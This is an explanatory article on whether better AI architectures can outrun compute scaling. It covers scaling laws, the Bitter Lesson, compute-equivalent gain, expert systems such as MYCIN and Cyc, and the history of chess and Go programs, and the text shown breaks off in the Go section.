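# Predictions that better AI architectures would outrun scaling, and how they turned out

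## What the predictions claim and how to score them

Artificial intelligence has advanced through both better designs and more computing power, and researchers have long disagreed about which matters more. Since the 1970s, some have predicted that a better design would achieve what more computing power could not, or would make that power unnecessary. They have predicted this for programs filled with expert knowledge, chips modelled on neurons, new kinds of neural network, and hybrids that join neural networks to formal logic. Several of these designs achieved little. One, the transformer, introduced in 2017, now underlies most large language models, and its users have spent more on computing than anyone before them.

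### Architecture, compute and scaling laws

The architecture of an AI system is its parts, how they connect and how information flows between them. Training a neural network sets the adjustable numbers within its architecture, called parameters. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run the system, usually counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that training a transformer takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

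Scaling means making the system bigger, and giving it more data and compute, while leaving the design largely alone. What made it attractive was that its results turned out to be predictable. Researchers measure a language model by its loss, a number that shows how badly it predicts text it has not seen, and they fit a curve to the losses of models of different sizes. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form of such a scaling law:

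L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, A sets the height of the curve and α sets how steeply it falls. The excess loss is the loss minus L∞.

Liu and Gore argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) that the excess loss of current language models, meaning the loss above the floor, is inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute. Halving it therefore takes 2^6, or 64, times the compute. Suppose the floor is 1.7 and a model trained with 10^18 operations has a loss of 2.5, an excess of 0.8. With 64 times the compute, the excess falls to 0.4 and the loss to 2.1. Another factor of 64 brings the loss to 1.9, so a total drop of 0.6 takes about 4,000 times the original compute.

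The returns from scaling are poor but steady. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the scaling curves are impressive because they hold over many orders of magnitude, not because of their exponents. A laboratory can therefore train small models cheaply and forecast how a very expensive one will perform. Nobody has a comparable curve for forecasting the gains from good ideas. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) recommended scaling as the lower-risk complement to the search for new architectures, because advances in architecture often depend on "unreliable epiphany".

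The curves are still only fits, and they can mislead. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) revised that advice. Its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training compute because it was trained on four times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues also reported that the ratio of a model's width to its depth could vary 40-fold with little effect on loss. But they tested this only on transformers, so the result is little evidence about other architectures.

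### The Bitter Lesson

The standard argument against betting on clever design comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. He notes that the price of computing has fallen exponentially for decades, but the compute available looks roughly constant over the few years of a typical research project. The obvious way to improve a system is then to build in what people know about the problem, which helps in the short run and satisfies researchers. Sutton argues that this built-in knowledge also makes the system complicated and hard to scale. Its progress levels off, and a simpler method overtakes it by using the far greater compute that soon becomes available. His evidence comes from the history of AI research on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

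*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year, through higher spending as well as cheaper chips. At that rate, a design that needs only a fifth as much compute has an advantage equal to about fourteen months of growth. Its rivals will pass it in a little over a year if it cannot make use of more compute, but if it can, it keeps its fivefold lead for as long as compute grows. The Important question about a new design is therefore whether it keeps improving with more compute.

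This is also why the essay still treats design as relevant. Sutton names two methods that scale: search, in which a program explores many possible moves or solutions, and learning, in which it adjusts itself to data or experience. People had to design both. His advice is to "build in only the meta-methods", the procedures by which a system finds things out, and to leave out what people have already found. He even praises modern vision networks that keep convolution, a hand-chosen structure that applies the same small filter across an image.

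Readers have often reduced the essay to a cruder claim. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes how the essay gave rise to the popular belief that "Scale Is All You Need". In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's milder reading, that hand-tuning by researchers works but scales much worse than compute. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes what a system's builders need to know from what the system should specialize in. As compute grows, the builders of a protein-folding system will need to know less about proteins, but the system will still do better if it concentrates on them.

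The essay's argument is weaker for symmetries, which Sutton lists among the things researchers should stop building in. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on neural networks that compute the forces between atoms. Networks with physical symmetries built into their architecture kept their advantage as they grew. Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher quoted in the science writer Michael Nielsen's notes on the essay, thinks the lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically, which seems a fair limit. Sutton himself told Patel that the lesson was an empirical observation about one period of 70 years and need not hold for the next 70.

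### Compute-equivalent gain

Comparing a better architecture with a larger compute budget requires measuring both in the same unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain for techniques that people apply to a model after its main training, and others have since used it for architectures. The gain is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. If the old method needs 10^20 operations to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2 × 10^19, the gain is 10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5.

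Because scaling curves are flat, modest improvements in loss correspond to respectable gains. Under the one-sixth power law, a design that cuts excess loss by 10% at every budget has a gain of (1/0.9)^6, or about 1.9.

Both methods should perform as well as they can for the compute they use. Otherwise, the gain partly reflects poor tuning of the old method. The gain also applies only to the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to use a calculator. A gain of 5 on an arithmetic benchmark does not make the calculator as useful overall as five times the training compute, which would have helped with nearly everything.

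Most important for what follows, the gain can change with the budget. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat it as a function of compute. Suppose the old design's excess loss is A · C^(−a) and the new one's is B · C^(−b), above the same floor. Setting the two equal and solving for the compute each needs gives

gain = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

where C is the old design's compute. If the exponents a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every budget. If b is larger, the gain grows without limit. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 to the LSTM, the leading language-model design before the transformer, and 0.093 to a modern transformer. On those figures, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's gain by about 1.9.

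### Three kinds of claim

People who say that a new design will "beat scaling" can mean quite different things.

A substitution claim is a prediction that the design will make large amounts of compute unnecessary. John McCarthy made a pure one in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), where he wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough for intelligence "if only we knew how to program them".

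An efficiency claim is a prediction that the design will reach the same result with a fixed fraction of the compute. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) cite a claim that Muon, a rule for updating a network's parameters, gives a 40% gain in compute efficiency over the usual rule at both small and large scales. Muon is part of the training method rather than the architecture.

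A slope claim is a prediction that a design's advantage will grow as compute grows. Chen and colleagues make one for a transformer that adds layers during training. They report a gain of 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21 operations and project a gain of 2.7 at 10^25.

| Claim | Compute-equivalent gain it implies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | So large that a big budget stops being an advantage | Users of the new design still get better results by spending more |
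| Efficiency | About the same at every budget | The gain fades in larger tests |
| Slope | Larger at larger budgets | The gain stays flat or shrinks across several budgets |

Researchers dispute whether architecture can change the slope at all. Hestness and colleagues tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and found that better models moved the error curve down without making it steeper. Liu and Gore think this is to be expected. They hypothesise that the exponents come from features that nearly all current language models share, such as the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, and that changes of detail affect only the coefficients. They say this needs more testing and that designs outside the present class might differ.

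Gundlach et al. and Chen et al. report the opposite, but their studies also have limits. The transformers in the Gundlach experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the team concedes that the LSTM's curve might improve with the years of tuning that transformers have had. Chen et al. checked their fit with a run that used eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The result landed on the predicted curve, but the figure of 2.7 is for more than 8,000 times that run's compute. Differences in slope probably exist but look rare, and a claim to have found one needs tests at several compute budgets.

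Small tests can also mislead in both directions. Chen and colleagues note that techniques which help small models sometimes stop helping larger ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes the reverse, an advance that does little or even makes results worse at a small compute budget but helps at a large one. A laboratory with little compute may discard such an idea. It is therefore useful to run a matched comparison, in which both designs get the same compute, data and tuning effort, and to repeat it at increasing budgets. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such procedure, which trains old and new designs on identical data at five budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations, and then again in a longer run with a billion-parameter model. The paper notes that academic researchers often have enough compute for only one small comparison, against baselines that differ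 from paper to paper.

### Scoring a prediction

For any past case, the verdict depends on the answers to a few questions:

1. Who predicted what, and when?
2. Against which rival?
3. What happened?
4. Why?

The hardest part of scoring these predictions is choosing the rival to compare against. A new design has to beat what scaling has produced by the time the design is ready. Compute is growing 4.1-fold a year, so if a design takes four years to mature, its rival will by then have about 280 times as much compute as at the start. Yet many of the comparisons in announcements of new architectures are with last year's system. A design can lose because the idea was wrong, because the hardware did not suit it, or because nobody paid for a proper test, and only the first reason counts much against the idea.

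Each design had one of four outcomes. It may have displaced scaling, so that large budgets stopped mattering. It may have made scaling more productive, in which case people adopted it and then spent more compute on it than before. It may have survived in a niche or as a component of other systems. Or researchers may have abandoned it. If a design made scaling more productive, the design succeeded but any prediction that it would replace scaling failed, so the design and the prediction need separate scores.

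Some predictions cannot be scored. McCarthy's remark about old computers has no date, and its condition makes it impossible to disprove, because as long as the machines fall short, one can reply that nobody yet knows how to program them. He acknowledged in the same document that the arrival of human-level intelligence could not be predicted because it needed new fundamental ideas. He also made a claim there that is easier to check, that a better understanding of the mechanisms of play would allow human-level chess programs to do far less computation than the programs of 2007. This claim specifies the task, the programs to compare against and the quantity to measure, but not a year. On the scaling side, Sutton's claim about which methods "ultimately" win also lacks a date. Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean 5 years, 20 or 100, so the claim gives no guidance on what to build in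 the next decade, when a hybrid may well be the best choice.

The best-known predictions are also a biased sample, because people remember a prediction when someone famous made it or when it succeeded or failed in a striking way. Wang and colleagues point out that companies such as DeepSeek, which regularly introduce new architectural ideas, rarely say in public which of them they dropped or why. Small successes are also easy to miss. Most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues measured had gains below 2x, and people seldom make bold predictions about improvements of that size. Sutton's examples are also a selection, and Nielsen answers them with factoring large integers, where human mathematical insight has delivered far more than faster chips have. So even if two in ten famous designs succeeded, the next one would not necessarily have a 20% chance. Contributors to the ArchSpace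 platform are asked to record their failed trials along with the rest, which would give a fairer sample in time, but the platform dates only from November 2026.

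## Expert systems and the Cyc project

In the 1970s and 1980s, the main alternative to giving programs more computing power was giving them more knowledge. An expert system is a program that stores what specialists know about one subject, usually as rules, and applies those rules to particular cases. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, cited the success of these programs to argue that knowledge matters more than fast search or ingenious reasoning. Douglas Lenat made the largest attempt to act on that argument. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and he worked on it until he died in 2023.

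### How an expert system reaches a diagnosis

Most expert systems keep their rules separate from the inference engine, the general procedure that decides which rule to apply next. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built one of the best known, MYCIN, at Stanford in the 1970s to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. In plain English, one of its rules is roughly: if the organism is Gram-negative (it does not hold a certain laboratory dye), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a specialist's confidence on a scale from −1 to 1.

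Suppose a laboratory has found bacteria in a patient's blood and the doctor wants to know which kind. MYCIN looks for rules whose conclusions would answer that question, such as the *Bacteroides* rule, and checks their conditions. If another rule could settle a condition, the program works back through that rule in the same way. Otherwise, it prompts the doctor for the answer. Programmers call this backward chaining.

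The doctor is certain of the dye test and the shape but only 0.8 sure that the organism is anaerobic. MYCIN takes the lowest of these figures, 0.8, and multiplies it by the rule's 0.6, which gives 0.48. If a second rule, about where the infection began, supports the same answer with a certainty of 0.5, it removes half of the remaining doubt and raises the total to 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74. After doing the same for other organisms, MYCIN uses its treatment rules to propose drugs that cover the likely ones.

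A few hundred rules of this kind need very little computing. The program can also display the rules it used, so a specialist who disagrees can find the faulty one and correct it. The arithmetic is rough, though. If both rules depend on the same fact, MYCIN counts it twice.

### The knowledge principle

Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the theory behind these programs in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). Their knowledge principle holds that a system performs a complex task well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". This knowledge includes facts, methods, models and rules of thumb. They reasoned that searching for a solution often takes a lot of effort, that storing the result of an earlier search takes little, and that an expert's rules are largely stored results.

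Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the benefit of adding knowledge to a program came in stages. Below some minimum, the program cannot even state the problem properly. Above it, each new rule helps more than the last, until the program matches an ordinary practitioner. They thought this took only 50 to 1,000 rules for many useful tasks, and that about as many again would take the program most of the way to expert level. Further rules would cover rare cases. They also proposed a bolder hypothesis, that intelligence needs no reasoning method beyond those already known, because strategies for reasoning are themselves knowledge.

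They noted that the time a task takes often grows exponentially with its size, as when a chess program looks more moves ahead. Faster or more parallel hardware divides that time by a constant, they argued, but knowledge may reduce the exponent. This resembles a slope claim, except that the advantage grows with the difficulty of the task rather than with the compute budget. They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the field's vain wishes. Two years earlier, in *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) had written that parallel computing was no panacea and that they would turn to it only if the system ran too slowly and better rules did not speed it up.

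### DENDRAL, MYCIN and XCON

The principle came out of DENDRAL, a program that Feigenbaum, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and others began at Stanford in 1965. DENDRAL worked out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. Lenat and Feigenbaum give the example of a compound with the formula C20H43N. The program had 42,867,912 possible structures to examine if it considered only which atoms could connect to which in three-dimensional space. The rules of chemical valence cut these to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum left 1,284,792, and basic chemical theory left 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance, a second kind of measurement, left one.

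Lenat and Feigenbaum remark that one could also have sped up a blind search 43 million times by building a machine with 43 million processors, perhaps by 1995. With computing speed doubling every two years, a gain of that size takes about 50 years. The compute-equivalent gain is enormous, but it applies to one problem and is measured against a very weak baseline, since no chemist would have tried every structure. Part of the gain also came from the extra instrument, because the resonance rules came with new data. Still, a few pages of chemistry could replace more computing than anyone in 1965 could hope to buy.

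In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues published a comparison of MYCIN with human doctors, in which eight outside specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They rated MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty specialists. Ten cases are few, and the margin over the best specialist was small, but matching specialists with a few hundred rules was impressive. Even so, hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care. Consultations were slow, and doctors had to type in everything the program needed.

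XCON, first called R1, was a commercial success. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it for Digital Equipment Corporation, whose customers ordered computers assembled from many separate components. XCON checked that an order was complete and worked out how the parts fitted together. Its engine was also simple. It started from the order and worked forward by applying rules whose conditions were met. Digital estimated that the system saved it about $40 million a year. By 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum had counted more than a thousand profitable expert systems.

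Nobody in these three cases compared a knowledge-rich program with a serious attempt to do the same job by learning from data with more compute. Such a comparison would hardly have been possible in the 1970s. The evidence supported the principle against its rivals at the time, blind search and general-purpose reasoning.

### Upkeep and brittleness

XCON also showed how much work it takes to maintain hand-written knowledge. Digital kept introducing products, and each one could make old rules wrong. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that the system had grown to about 6,200 rules and that roughly half of them changed every year. That is about a dozen changes every working day, each of which could interfere with rules someone else had written. XCON still performed well, but its maintainers found it harder and harder to change, and Digital reorganised the rules under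 a stricter method.

The other weakness was brittleness. An expert system can work very well inside its subject and fail absurdly just outside it, usually without warning. Lenat and Feigenbaum's example is a skin-disease program that might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. They also describe a program that schedules factory machines. If someone drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, a worker realises that the machine can still cut large parts but not small ones that would fall through. The program cannot work this out because it represents the machine at one fixed level of detail.

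Joining many expert systems together did not help, because their builders had simplified the world in different ways. A scheduling program might represent time in a way that a repair program could not use. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that specialised systems would need a shared base of general knowledge before they could work together.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry took a different approach to the same kind of AI by launching the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build parallel computers designed for logical inference. The machines were meant to perform between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, and the planners hoped they would support large knowledge bases and conversation in ordinary language. The government spent more than 50 billion yen on the project.

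The engineers built the machines and reached the lower end of the speed target, but the hoped-for applications did not follow. Few customers wanted the specialised hardware, and ordinary workstations were improving quickly. When the main programme ended in 1992, the ministry offered the software for free. The result fits Lenat and Feigenbaum's view that inference speed was not the main obstacle. It also shows the risk of tying a design to special hardware while general-purpose chips are getting cheaper.

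Japan's Fifth Generation project may have had its most lasting effect abroad. Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that the United States could lose its lead, and American companies set up a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, where Lenat began Cyc.

### Cyc's plan and timetable

Lenat's work on Cyc grew out of two of his earlier programs. The first, AM, began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules for finding interesting new concepts. It produced many surprising results and then stalled. Its successor, Eurisko, could also revise its own rules, and ran for several thousand hours of processor time in half a dozen subjects before it too stalled. Lenat had expected processor time to be the limit, but he concluded that the programs had stalled because they started with too little knowledge.

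Lenat (1995) describes a circular problem. A program needs common sense to understand text, but it would have to read to learn common sense, and learning happens "at the fringe of what one already knows". His solution was to "prime the pump" by writing roughly a million statements by hand.

The 1985 plan used a one-volume desk encyclopedia as its guide. The team would first encode about 400 articles, each of a different type. Between 1988 and 1993, 10 to 50 people would add the remaining 30,000 or so, mostly by copying a similar entry and editing it. Lenat and colleagues estimated that each person would encode one paragraph per day, for a total of about 150 person-years. They also wanted to encode the common knowledge that encyclopedia articles omit. For example, the article on coke, the fuel, describes how people heat coal to make it and use it to extract metal from ore, but omits that the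 metal must be worth more than the coke and the ore for the process to be worthwhile.

The 1987 paper set out three stages:

1. People enter a large, broad knowledge base by hand.
2. Once the system knows enough, it learns faster by reading than people can type.
3. When it reaches the limits of human knowledge, it learns by doing its own research.

Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the first stage to need fewer than a million frames. A frame is a structured entry that holds many facts about one concept. They estimated that this stage would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They expected learning by reading to take about another decade and produce "a system with human-level breadth and depth". With a 1984 start, the reading should have begun around 1994 and the system should have matched people around 2004.

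The authors were more careful about these dates than their reputation suggests. They called the evidence for the knowledge principle overwhelming, the basis for the three stages moderate, and the evidence that the programme might be finished within the century only suggestive. In the profile *Doug Lenat*, Lenat talks of taking "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works". Such odds imply that he expected to fail, but the published timetables did not include them.

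### What the project cost and what it achieved

Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) is the fullest history of the project, and a hostile one. It agrees with the primary papers on the main points of the plan, including the 400 articles, the 150 person-years and the three stages. It is less reliable on some details. Liu presents the decision to encode what encyclopedias leave unsaid as a lesson of the first five years, but it was already in the 1985 plan. Liu also says that in 1987 Lenat was telling a story about a program that diagnosed his own rusty car with measles, but the car in the 1987 paper is hypothetical, not Lenat's.

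Cycorp, the company Lenat formed in 1995 to continue the work, published little, so there is less evidence from the later years to check predictions against. The table lists the two early plans alongside later forecasts that Liu collected from Lenat's reports and interviews.

| Forecast made | What Lenat and his colleagues expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | About 30,000 encyclopedia articles encoded by 1993 | The team rewrote the system around 1990 and had a million assertions by 1995 |
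| 1987 | A decade of hand entry, then a decade of reading that ends at human level | Staff were still checking each new entry by hand in 2023 |
| About 1990 | Enough knowledge to "prime the pump" by 1995 | In 2015 Lenat put the pump at 95% primed |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and all that humanity knows by about 2011 | About 30 million assertions by 2022 |

By Liu's count, Cyc eventually took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, ten times the labour forecast in 1987 and four times the money, or somewhat less than four times after inflation. It is fairer to judge Cyc by what it could do once spending reached the amount Lenat and Feigenbaum had said it would need. Cyc held about 1.5 million assertions in 2001 and had cost about $60 million by 2002, and people were still teaching it.

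If Cyc had begun to acquire knowledge by itself, the cost of each new assertion should have fallen sharply as the system took over from its staff. Liu estimates that it stayed near $5 from 1990 to 2010 and was about $0.70 after 2015. This sevenfold fall is real progress, but it came late, when Cycorp was adding more business rules for its customers. These rules may explain the fall, because they are already written down and so are easier to encode than common sense.

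Cyc failed at the reading step, and the second stage of the 1987 programme never properly began. By about 2000, Cyc could turn its logical statements into stiff English, but going from English to logic was much harder. Liu cites a 2006 paper from the project in which an automatic method translated sentences correctly about half the time. In the two applications that outsiders know most about, users typed a question and then chose among interpretations the system suggested.

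Inference was also harder than Lenat and Feigenbaum had supposed when they hypothesised that known methods of reasoning would be enough. By 2007 Cyc had more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules, plus higher-level modules that chose which of them to run. Its most general reasoner was so slow that the system worked faster without it, and the team switched it off in 2010.

Cyc found some customers. From 2004 to 2008 it powered a database of terrorist groups and attacks that held more than 200,000 assertions. At the Cleveland Clinic it helped doctors find patients for research by turning questions such as "which patients had this valve replacement?" into formal queries. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Lucid, a company set up to sell the technology, was also working with banks and financial firms. These uses resemble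 those of other expert systems and database tools, and Liu found no evidence that Cyc's general knowledge gave it an advantage over competitors.

### The case for the defence

Defenders of the knowledge-based approach can point first to products that work. XCON saved money for years, and Cycorp stayed in business for decades after most of its rivals had gone. Insurers, banks and tax software still use rule engines to decide whether a claim or an application meets written conditions. Writing the rules into a program makes sense in these jobs because the rules already exist on paper and a company may have to explain each decision. These successes support the knowledge principle in narrow subjects, where Feigenbaum first found it, but they provide little evidence about whether a million hand-written entries lead to general intelligence.

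The best evidence that Cyc's breadth was useful comes from Lenat. In a 2019 talk, he said that the Cleveland Clinic project had needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions it used to answer questions were already there. If so, the general knowledge saved a good deal of work. But nobody published a test of the clinic's system with the common-sense knowledge removed, so there is no way to tell whether a small purpose-built system would have answered as well. Former employees have suggested in online discussions that much of the success of Cyc's projects came from algorithms its engineers had written for each customer. These accounts are anecdotal but consistent with the kinds of product Cycorp sold.

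The argument that Cyc never had a fair test at full size is harder to settle. The 1985 plan said that if connecting Cyc to other programs brought no improvement, it might be necessary to wait until Cyc approached its final size. That projected size then changed from under a million frames in 1987 to 100 million assertions in 2001. If a frame holds about 30 assertions, the 30 million assertions Cyc had in 2022 equal roughly the million frames of the original plan. Lenat and Feigenbaum had also thought that 20% to 50% of common knowledge would be enough. By their own estimates, Cyc was probably big enough to judge.

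Outsiders never properly evaluated Cyc. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two researchers sympathetic to symbolic methods, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what it contained or could do. Cycorp was largely responsible, since it controlled access to the full system. The lack of a public demonstration after forty years counts against the prediction.

The wider idea still has supporters. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees that AI must somehow have a great deal of knowledge about the world built in. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, write that the goal of a comprehensive resource like Cyc persists. In his last paper, written with Marcus, Lenat hoped that language models could translate from English, which Cyc had never mastered.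 This was one of several proposals to combine neural networks with rules.

Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that a capable system needs an enormous amount of ordinary knowledge, but wrong about how the system would get that knowledge. They wrote in 1987 that learning would not be an effective way to build the first large store, so people would have to write it. Language models have since acquired such a store by training on text, with no hand-entered base, and they handle the sort of sentence that Lenat used to show why common sense had to come first. Training them took far more data and compute than anyone had in 1987, when writing the knowledge by hand was a reasonable thing to try.

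In their 1987 paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum allowed that a large enough increase in hardware speed might be enough, without much knowledge, for some tasks where the required level of performance is fixed. Two of their examples were beating every human at chess and understanding speech in real time.

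## Chess, Go and speech recognition

Chess, Go and speech recognition are three of Sutton's main examples in *The Bitter Lesson*. He is right that hand-written expertise lost in all three, but the winning systems contained more hand-built knowledge than his essay suggests, and much of their progress came from better algorithms.

### Chess programs that imitated masters

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move with the best outcome if both sides play well. The number of positions grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. With about 35 legal moves per turn, looking eight plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) leads to 35^8 positions, or about 2.3 trillion. Human masters consider very few of these, so many researchers thought a program should do the same.

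The most famous of them was Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and an electrical engineer. He described his method in a 1970 book and spent more than two decades working on Pioneer, a program meant to implement it. According to Reznitsky and Chudakoff, Pioneer followed masters' techniques for scoring positions and discarding moves, and worked with groups of pieces and the paths they could take towards a goal.

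Botvinnik's program, Pioneer, never got far enough to test the idea that a model of a master's thinking could succeed. The computer scientist Hans Berliner complained in *Playing Computer Chess in the Human Style* (about 1993) that nobody had ever published a game it had played. Botvinnik's 1970 book set 60 problems for the future program, and his 1984 book showed its solution to one of them. He turned down a paid trip to the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton and the use of a computer 100 times faster than his usual type. In 1993 he was still criticising a rival for doubting the idea.

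The chess journalist Friedel (2020) recalls visiting Botvinnik's team in 1982 with Ken Thompson, who had built the chess machine Belle. Thompson showed them a position in which a future champion had won by sacrificing his queen, but Friedel had removed a pawn, so the sacrifice now lost the game. After much calculation on paper, the team said their program would find the sacrifice in under two minutes.

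Berliner was an angry critic, but he was open to human-style chess. In his 1974 thesis he used a pawn ending to argue that programs needed a global strategy, because a five-ply search would choose the wrong move. At the 1989 championship, several programs solved the same ending in 3 to 20 seconds using brute force and tables of positions they had already examined. By then Berliner was combining knowledge with search on special hardware. In 1988 his machine Hitech had become the first to beat a grandmaster, as Spice recounts in *Hans Berliner Was a Pioneer in Computer Chess*.

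Berliner also explained why expertise was so hard to encode. He estimated that judging one of Botvinnik's endings correctly without search would take 20 pages of code, whereas a program could probably settle it by searching 20 more positions. Chess has many thousands of such situations.

### Deep search and Deep Blue

Deep search became practical partly because of alpha-beta pruning, an algorithm that skips lines that cannot affect the decision. If a move loses the queen to one reply, the program can reject it without examining the opponent's other replies. With about 35 legal moves per position, searching eight plies takes about 2 × 35^4, or 3 million, positions if the program examines the best moves first, instead of 2.3 trillion without pruning. The reduction grows with depth, so the compute-equivalent gain from this general algorithm rises with the compute budget.

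Ken Thompson measured how much deeper search improved play by having versions of Belle play each other. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reports that each extra ply added about 200 Elo points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less for stronger programs. A player with a 200-point lead can expect to score about 76%. In 1980 Belle tied for the world computer championship with Chaos, one of the last programs that considered only selected moves, and won the playoff convincingly. The survey *Computer Chess and Search* calls this result perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search could make up for missing knowledge. A single playoff is weak evidence, but Thompson's experiments support the same conclusion.

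IBM's Deep Blue took this approach much further, but it lost its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. The match was level after four games, and Kasparov won the last two. Hsu (1999), who designed the machine's chips, concluded in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that speed alone "apparently didn't suffice", and thought that Kasparov had exploited gaps in the machine's knowledge. For the 1997 rematch, his team decided to put as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible on the chip and made speed the second priority.

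The new machine had 480 of these chips and examined 200 million positions a second. It generally looked about 12 plies ahead, and up to 40 along lines with forced replies. It scored positions with about 8,000 features, many of them based on experts' analysis of games that earlier versions had lost. In an example Nielsen gives, a rook behind one of its own pawns got about half the credit for an open file if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn. The Deep Blue team considered this rule critical in the second game of the rematch. The team also changed the features' weights between games.

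Deep Blue won the rematch, but IBM had more than doubled the number of chips and improved the evaluation, so comparing the two matches can't separate the effect of speed from that of knowledge. Hsu later reported a more useful test, in which he slowed a single chip by a factor of five to ten and it still beat commercial programs 10–0. He attributed this to the work on typical computer weaknesses.

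Jonathan Schaeffer's team made a similar judgement about checkers after their program Chinook lost to the champion Marion Tinsley in 1992. In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) wrote that current brute-force techniques alone would not be enough to beat human champions. Chinook took the title in 1994, when Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six draws. In 2007 the team used search and an enormous database of endgames to prove that perfect play leads to a draw.

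Chess engines kept using hand-written evaluation for another two decades. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules and learned the game by playing against itself. It beat the leading engine, Stockfish, though on much more powerful hardware. Stockfish's developers added a neural network to score positions in 2020 and later removed the hand-written evaluation. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, which seems likely given how much compute AlphaZero's training needed.

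### Go from hand-written rules to AlphaGo Zero

Go was harder than chess. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and more than 130,000 in Go, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). Nobody could write a good scoring function for Go either, because the value of a stone can depend on groups on the other side of the board. Early programs relied on hand-written patterns and rules. In the Ing challenge, which ran until 2000, the best of them played strong teenagers and received extra stones at the start. Grace found that the record improved in one year from a win with 17 extra stones to a win with 13, but then went as long as three years without improving.

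Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom and others developed in 2006, largely avoided the need for a scoring function. The program plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end and counts the wins. It spends more of its time on moves that look good or that it has hardly tried. A common rule is to try next the move with the highest value of

w/n + c · √(ln N / n)

where w is the number of wins in n trials of that move, N is the total number of trials and c sets how much to explore. Suppose one move has won 60 games out of 100 and another has won 5 out of 10. With c = 1 the first scores 0.82 and the second 1.19, so the program tries the second again. The rule itself contains no knowledge of Go, although programmers often added hand-written patterns to make the trial games more realistic. In tests that Grace collected, doubling the number of trials added about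 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, and less as the programs became stronger.

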